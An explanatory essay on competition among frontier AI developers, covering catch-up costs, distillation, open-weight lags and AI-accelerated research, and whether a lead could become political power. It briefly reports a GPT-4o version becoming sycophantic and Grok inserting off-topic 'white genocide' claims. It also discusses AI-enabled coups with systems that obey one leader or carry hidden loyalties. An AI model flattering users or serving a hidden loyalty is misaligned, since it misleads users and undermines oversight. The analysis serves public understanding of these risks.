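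### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

As the cost of developing a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market for AI is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra found it unclear whether the cost or the market would grow faster. The economist John Sutton proposed a general answer to such questions in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. In some industries the amount depends on technology, because every producer needs a plant of a certain size. As such a market grows, more firms can cover the cost and concentration falls. In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising, because a better product takes customers from rivals. Sutton called these costs endogenous. When the market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable and every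 firm spends more, so the additional revenue goes toward this higher spending and leaves little room for new firms.

A simple version of the model shows how this works. Customers spend a total of S and buy whatever offers the most quality for the money, and N identical firms decide how much to sell. Each firm then earns S ÷ N² before fixed costs. If entry costs a set amount F, firms enter until S ÷ N² = F, which gives

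N = √(S ÷ F)

A market four times as large supports twice as many firms. Now suppose that firms can choose their quality, and that raising it by 1% raises the fixed cost by β%. Each firm improves its product until a further improvement no longer pays, which happens when 2S(N − 1)² ÷ N³ = βF. Together with S ÷ N² = F, this gives

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

The equation no longer includes the size of the market. The market supports about three firms if β is 3 and six or seven if β is 10, whether it is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. Only F, the amount each firm spends, grows with the market.

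AI fits this description fairly well so far. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $105 billion by August 2026. The number of companies at the frontier has hardly changed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic led the ranking in November 2024, with Meta in the top ten. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, listed the same five as the only companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build AGI, and they were still the five largest users of compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and that this number had risen only weakly since 2010.

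Under the theory, the market has a small number of competitors, but not necessarily just one. It can support more firms when β is high, meaning that quality is expensive to raise, and in AI it is very expensive. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. These steeply diminishing returns make it hard for any one company to outspend the others by enough to make them give up.

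### How large is the fixed cost?

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar, argue that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion, the cost of inference at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, a second firm with an equally good model would raise the combined cost of training and inference from $6 billion to $7 billion, an increase of 17%. Customers might well accept that increase in return for a choice of suppliers.

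But this counts only the final training run. Research as a whole may have taken close to $10 billion of the $16 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, so a second company that duplicated it would add around 60% to that spending, before staff costs. Anthropic's spending that year gives the same percentage. Much of the money goes towards future models, so a company could in principle stop spending it, but it would then fall behind within months. Sutton's model therefore treats such spending as part of the cost of staying in the market.

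Goldstein and Salib's argument about user data is stronger. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems and software environments to practise in, most of which do not come from users. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. Korinek and Vipra also judged that user data was not the main source of improvement.

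That could change. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead through reinforcement learning that draws directly on user feedback. The practice environments are also expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. So far, reinforcement learning has reduced the advantage of having many users but added to the fixed cost.

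Customers have also been less loyal than the comparison with social media suggests. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the generative AI market. Anthropic's share was too small to be listed separately. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was $68 billion.

### What a follower pays

A fast follower matches a leading model some months later at lower cost. Goldstein and Salib expect this competition to continue indefinitely, for two reasons.

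One reason the cost of training may not keep competitors out is the scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the compute used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has an error only about 12% higher, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. MIT IDE (2026), a research centre on the digital economy, also describes models in which cheaply trained systems gradually approach the best ones.

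A small difference in error can still matter a great deal to customers. Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps and another in 2%. The first will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 13%. As customers hand over longer tasks, a modest lead becomes more valuable.

The second reason is that the same performance gets cheaper to reproduce. A widely used estimate by Epoch AI researchers, from 2024, has the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months, which is a factor of 2.83 a year. Chips have also delivered about 49% more computing per dollar each year. After t months, the cost of matching a model is therefore

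share of the original cost = 0.5^(t/8) ÷ 1.49^(t/12)

This comes to 49% after six months, 24% after one year and 6% after two.

Newer estimates of the first rate are mostly higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred about three times a year from the falling prices of open models. In early 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of ten times a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, although the median of the trends it combines is 16. The table applies the formula to several of these rates, with the same 49% improvement in chips.

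| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| 2.83-fold (halving every eight months) | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 50-fold (high end of the interval) | 12% | 1% | 0.02% |

Even at the lowest rate, a company willing to wait a year pays about a third of the original price. But following is harder than the table suggests, because much of the measured progress may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in very small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. A follower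 with a small budget gains less from such a method than the leader did.

The assumption about chips can also fail. Hourly rental prices for chips rose by about 30% in 2026, so a follower that rented them paid more for the same computing. If compute requirements halved every eight months while rental prices rose by 30% a year, matching a year-old model would cost 46% as much as the original, almost twice what the standard formula gives.

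### What DeepSeek's $5 million paid for

The best-known follower is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released its V3 model in late 2024. V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4, and DeepSeek says it cost just over $5 million to train. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 for its reasoning model, R1, but this covered only the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

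The $5.6 million excludes experiments, failed runs, salaries and chip purchases. If the final run used the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 took $24 million to $46 million of compute, plus staff costs. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's published figure for GPT-4 omits the same kinds of cost, and that anyone can now reproduce a V3-level model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. They are right about OpenAI's figure, but the claim about reproducing V3 applies mainly to companies that already have skilled engineers, and it holds only as long as someone keeps publishing the methods.

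DeepSeek's achievement was also close to what the older trend would predict. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and the formula with eight-month halving gives 8% of the original cost after that time. Altman gave $100 million as a minimum for GPT-4, and 8% of that is $8 million. DeepSeek spent somewhat less and got a better model, but the difference is too small to need a special explanation.

Some later comparisons are harder to explain. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1, released three months later, scores 142.2 and took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth as much. Even if compute requirements fell tenfold a year, a model released three months later should still need more than half as much compute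 as Claude. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic, or its model may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Followers can also learn from the leaders' models.

### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which is usually called distillation. This lets a follower benefit from some of the leader's investment for the price of the queries. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, whereas about four billion were enough to transfer the reasoning skills of DeepSeek's R1 to other models.

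How much this saves is uncertain. The evidence Epoch AI collected weakly suggests that a follower can manage with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Smaller copies also perform worse. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to do at its own expense.

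Leaders can make copying harder by restricting access to their strongest models or keeping them for internal use. They would give up some revenue, but a follower that depends on distillation would fall further behind.

### Falling costs help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more organisations, including small developers, can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every organisation gets better results from the same budget. The largest investors use these improvements to go further and are usually the first to reach new abilities. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz conclude that falling costs help large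 investors keep their lead.

A short calculation shows how a gap in compute turns into a delay. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. With methods improving by a factor of 2.83, effective compute grows about 14-fold. If the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and both use equally good methods, then

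delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, the delay is about seven months. If distillation also reduces the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, the delay shrinks to between three and five months.

Matching an old model gets cheaper every month, but keeping a constant delay behind the leader gets more expensive, because the follower must also quintuple its compute every year. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader would pay about $40 million for a final run when the leader pays $400 million. If the cost of the leader's run grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would reach $60 billion in 2030, and the follower would need $6 billion for its own run and several times that for research.

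### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how quickly followers catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the date each major model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175.

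The lag grows by one day each day between releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI found a similar lag in general ability. The lag averaged about three months in October 2025 and has averaged four months since January 2026. The four-month lag equals 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The calculation with distillation gives a lag in the same range, three to five months, but the inputs to that calculation are rough guesses, so the agreement may be partly luck.

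Followers do less well in some fields. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The gap also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune their models to a test they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to new tasks. All these comparisons leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so they understate how far ahead those companies are.

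The leading developer's advantage seems to last three to four months on public measures of general ability, and more than six months on work that is harder to imitate. Both are short compared with the decades for which a railway could keep its advantage. Goldstein and Salib write that railways would have been much less of a problem in the nineteenth century if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

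### Why followers give their models away

Open-weight models help competition more than closed models of the same quality, because other firms can run them without paying for any training. But this depends on companies choosing to give away models that were expensive to train. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta did so because it earned its money from advertising and its early Llama models were too far behind the leaders to attract attention in any other way. A company in that position loses little by publishing its weights, but has more to lose once it catches up.

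Several companies have become less open. Meta promoted open models in 2024 but offered its Muse Spark model only as a service in April 2026. Alibaba, whose Qwen family includes some of the most widely used open-weight models, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights and said it rivalled the best American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Withholding the weights was not entirely new for Alibaba, since Epoch AI also lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through the company's service.

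Baidu gave up its closed approach after DeepSeek's success, and Amazon released Ergo's weights two weeks after Alibaba withheld those of Qwen4-Max, so no single company can end the supply of open-weight models. The supply would be in danger if all the strong followers decided that selling access was more profitable, or if the cost of keeping up rose to billions of dollars per model. Qwen4-Max still competes with OpenAI and Anthropic on price, but because it is available only as a service, other companies cannot run it themselves or build on its weights.

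### Where newcomers can still compete

Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can enter and leave it without losing much of what they invested. The market for work that last year's models do well is close to contestable. A company can download an open-weight model, rent chips by the hour and start selling its answers. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. A developer that raised its prices for routine work would soon lose customers.

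Entry at the frontier is possible but very expensive. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding because Musk could raise the money. A June 2025 forum post put the cost of a frontier training system at $7 billion to $11 billion that year and $35 billion to $45 billion in 2026. A newcomer can rent one for a few months, but it cannot recover the cost of a disappointing model. Money does not guarantee customers either, and xAI's new owner, SpaceX, now rents much of its computing power to Anthropic.

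Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had invented the transformer and had far more money and computing power. This is good evidence that an early technical lead need not last, but weaker evidence that new competitors can enter today, because OpenAI started in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, when training a frontier model cost a small fraction of what it does now.

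A lead of a few months is also worth much more than its length might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading firms. Brand, security concerns and better products explain part of the difference, but many customers evidently pay more for a model that is a few months ahead, and only about five companies can currently offer one. The lead could lengthen if the best models speed up their developers' research.

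At the frontier, therefore, a few companies compete with one another, and many cheaper suppliers are just behind them. The markets for chips and large data centres remain the hardest for new competitors to enter. Goldstein and Salib leave these markets out of their main argument but agree that they look more concentrated than the market for models.

Competition on this scale creates a problem for investors in frontier AI companies. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four leading AI companies take in $10 trillion each. Competition forces prices down until each company keeps only 1% of its revenue as profit, or $100 billion a year, and customers receive almost all the benefit. Investors who expected such margins would hesitate to pay for a training run costing trillions of dollars, so fewer companies might be willing to lead, even though catching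 up with the leaders remained easy.

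## Could a lead in AI turn into lasting political power?

The best developers are only a few months ahead of companies that spend far less, and a lead that short would not normally give anyone political power. Some researchers still expect AI to concentrate power, so that a few people could impose their will on everyone else without effective checks. They argue that AI could speed up AI research and so turn a lead of months into a much longer one. Customers and governments would then depend on the leader, which could use that dependence to gain political control. The evidence is strongest for faster research and weakest for political control.

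### Faster research through AI

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The essay describes a possible future stage, called "closing the loop" or recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents build and train their own successors. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this stage and that reaching it is not inevitable, but the company is clearly aiming for it. Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's prospectus line by line, describes closing the loop as the core of the business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

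The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

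The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Most of the tests have clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

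METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on models it expected to build rather than ones it had observed.

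### What a doubling implies

Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive for overall progress to double, because part of that progress comes from bigger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Let a be the yearly growth of efficiency and c the yearly growth of training compute, both as natural logarithms. If overall progress becomes s times as fast and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

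required speed-up in methods = (s × (a + c) − c) ÷ a

Suppose that efficiency normally improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and compute grows fivefold. Doubling the overall rate of progress then requires efficiency to improve 2.7 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, research output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to do 2.7² ≈ 7 times as much work.

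Cotra's own range is fourfold to ninefold, or perhaps tenfold once the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models. If the true speed-up is only 1.4 times, the same calculation gives less than a threefold gain in labour.

### Would scarce compute hold research back?

A company can copy an AI researcher thousands of times, but it cannot copy the chips on which those researchers test their ideas. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and experiment compute K start out equally important, research output is

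R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square-root rule that Cotra used. The table shows the factor by which output grows if labour increases while compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double output, but if σ is 2, a company with enough of them could pull far ahead.

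*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, the paper estimates σ at 2.58, which would mean that the two replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment of realistic size took more compute each year. When the paper counts such experiments instead of raw compute, its estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make additional researchers useless without additional experiments.

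Neither result is reliable. They are based on only 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption does no harm if the ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed. Theoretical work has not settled the matter either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves the bottleneck in experiments to later research.

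METR's findings count somewhat against a tight bottleneck. If σ were 0.5, methods could improve at most twice as fast, which would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast at the growth rates above. METR's central estimate is higher, but the confidence interval includes 1.6 and the estimate with other developers' models is lower. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

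### Will the acceleration feed itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress need not keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. In their model this happens if

(growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of log efficiency) > 1

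Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product of the three terms has to exceed 1. The first term is 1, because efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, and the third is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That comes to ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated their productivity gain. The later twelvefold figure also gives about 9% per point if models improved by about two points a month after April, the pace that Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply, because the rise from four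 to twelve would then have taken about 12 points. This suggests that AI research is not yet accelerating under its own power. But these inputs are rough, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to rise.

The acceleration could also come in spurts. Suppose a training process has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one stage, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, and further gains would have to come from the other stage.

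Concentration depends on whether the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. Suppose every developer doubles its pace once it has a model as good as Anthropic's best model of October 2025. A follower four months behind reaches that level four months later and speeds up too. It is still four months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the gap in ability has doubled. The four-month delay grows only if the leader has something the follower cannot get, such as a much better unreleased model or enough compute to run many more AI researchers.

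So far, the delay between the best public models and comparable open-weight models has hardly changed. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at one leading company, but only a plausible argument that this will give anyone a long lead.

### Would customers and states depend on the leader?

A supplier's power over a customer depends on what the customer could use instead. A business that loses access to the best model today can switch to a competitor's, or to an open-weight model that is a few months older, so the threat of cutting it off is weak. That threat would become stronger if the gap in ability between the best model and these alternatives widened, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

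They also expect progress to be fastest in narrow tasks whose results computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A company with a long lead in those fields could earn a lot of money, but a hospital or a tax office might have little need for its latest model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more general reason to doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. If AI spreads in the same way, competitors will have plenty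 of time to catch up before the economy depends on any one company.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing rapidly, which suggests that adoption is not slow. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Many customers are evidently buying AI before they reorganise their work around it. An organisation that takes ten years to build its work around a supplier's AI may also take nearly as long to leave that supplier, a drawback of slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument makes easy to overlook.

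Governments already depend on private technology in other fields. In 2022, Ukraine's army was relying on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, when Elon Musk refused a request to extend its coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In AI, the clearest case is China's dependence on foreign memory chips. But the US government has used that dependence to its advantage, and chip companies have lost customers as a result.

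States depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, but they do not yet depend on any single AI model developer. That could change if the leading developer got so far ahead that its rivals could not replace it.

### Lobbying and information

A company that many others depend on can protect its position through ordinary political means. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate over AI regulation. Rivalry among developers limits the political influence any one of them can buy, at least on questions that divide them, but it offers no protection where their interests coincide, such as on taxes on AI companies.

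Information may matter more than money. Legislators who want to know how fast AI is advancing have to rely largely on the companies that build it. For the METR assessment, for example, Anthropic let METR examine its evidence but decided which parts the public could read. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to use its subpoena power to get the full report.

Developers also influence what their users read. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange, but a slight, consistent bias would have been much harder to notice. No one has shown that a developer has used its products to change the outcome of an election, so this danger remains a conjecture, although the technical means exist.

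### Governments that no longer need their people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while a company needs workers and customers. If AI took over more of these roles, people would lose influence even if they kept the right to vote. Competition would be enough to cause this, without an AI rebellion or a single breakthrough, because institutions that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not.

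In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that income from AI would affect governments the way the resource curse does. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people because it does not need to tax educated and productive workers. Relying on AI income instead of taxing workers would be a large change in the United States, where individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

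The evidence from oil states is disputed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross used data from 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed individual countries over much longer periods, and they found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from if they exist before the money arrives.

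Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and most democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else. No country has tested what happens when a government can do without nearly all of its citizens' work.

The account also assumes that AI progress continues smoothly while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several scenarios of gradual disempowerment. The assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment or a political crisis could interrupt the investment that AI progress depends on. The mechanism is coherent, but its application to AI is still conjecture.

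It is also unclear who would gain. If a government owned or heavily taxed the AI companies, it would depend less on its citizens. If it relied on a handful of companies for most of its revenue, those companies would have more influence over it. Either outcome would weaken the public, but the remedies differ.

### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme outcome, a coup, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Taking over a state by force has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. The report's main concerns are AI systems that obey one leader unconditionally, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and a small group's exclusive access to AI far more capable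 than anyone else's.

The main objection is that states have armies, courts and police, and companies do not. Public dependence has not protected companies from their governments. Most American households relied on AT&T for telephone service when the US government broke it up in 1984. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A developer that tried to defy its government would also need electricity, chips and staff, which the government could restrict by law.

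This objection is convincing when a company attempts a takeover alone. It is much less convincing when the attempt is made by a head of government, or by an official working with a developer, because they would control the powers meant to restrain the company. Rival developers could still offer some protection if they had comparable systems and were willing to help those resisting the takeover.

No such seizure has happened, and no current army could operate without people, so this is the most speculative part of the argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend clear rules about whom AI systems may serve, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest models for more than one institution. These safeguards do not depend on a precise forecast, and they would be much easier to introduce before governments and armies rely on AI.

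### Who controls the leading developers?

Very few people already control the five developers with the most compute. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, and Musk has extensive voting power at SpaceX. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

At Anthropic, control rests on special classes of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two that matter most:

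- A company that belongs to the seven co-founders has a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions. It also lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, has the Class T share. This lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

Public investors share the remaining 49.9% of general votes. They were warned in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that if most of the founders cannot agree, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Amazon and Google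 hold non-voting shares.

The founders' control of Anthropic does not depend on how much of it they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and all seven together own about 10%. These percentages are estimates based on a total of about 17 billion shares, inferred from the 846.8 million shares (about 5% of the company) that Anthropic set aside for its Public Benefit Fund. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, but this would not reduce the votes attached to the Class F share.

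The trust can limit the founders only up to a point. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, and the trustees include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The trust's original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders intervene. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called the arrangement a "modest experiment". The trust has not yet faced a public test in which safety and profit clearly conflicted.

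OpenAI has a similar arrangement (Fortune, 2026). A nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. An October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general set the terms, but a critic quoted by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask for changes if those terms make it harder to sell shares to the public. Formal control had already proved weak in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

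These structures protect the developers from investors who want quick profits, but they also leave investors little power to stop the people in charge from abusing their position. The remaining checks are employees, who can refuse to work, and governments.

### One national project or several developers?

If a few companies are going to build AGI anyway, some people would prefer the government to bring them together. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because private companies could not protect the technology from foreign spies. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

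A single project would have advantages. Its managers could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival. The government would have to protect only one set of secrets, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues against centralisation, mainly because a merged project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI and so would concentrate power. The paper finds that a merger would end the race among Western companies but could also lead China to increase its own efforts, and that the effect on security is uncertain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that other states would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a threat and might try to sabotage it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI to a few organisations because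 a failure at any of them would then do more damage.

If each developer has a 2% chance of trying to abuse its power, the chance of at least one attempt is 2% with one developer and almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵) with five independent developers. Having five developers is therefore safer only if the presence of rivals prevents about four out of five attempts from succeeding. Supporters of a single project doubt that rivals would be that effective. Opponents reply that a single developer's chance would be higher than 2%, because a monopoly on AGI would attract people who want power and give them less to fear.

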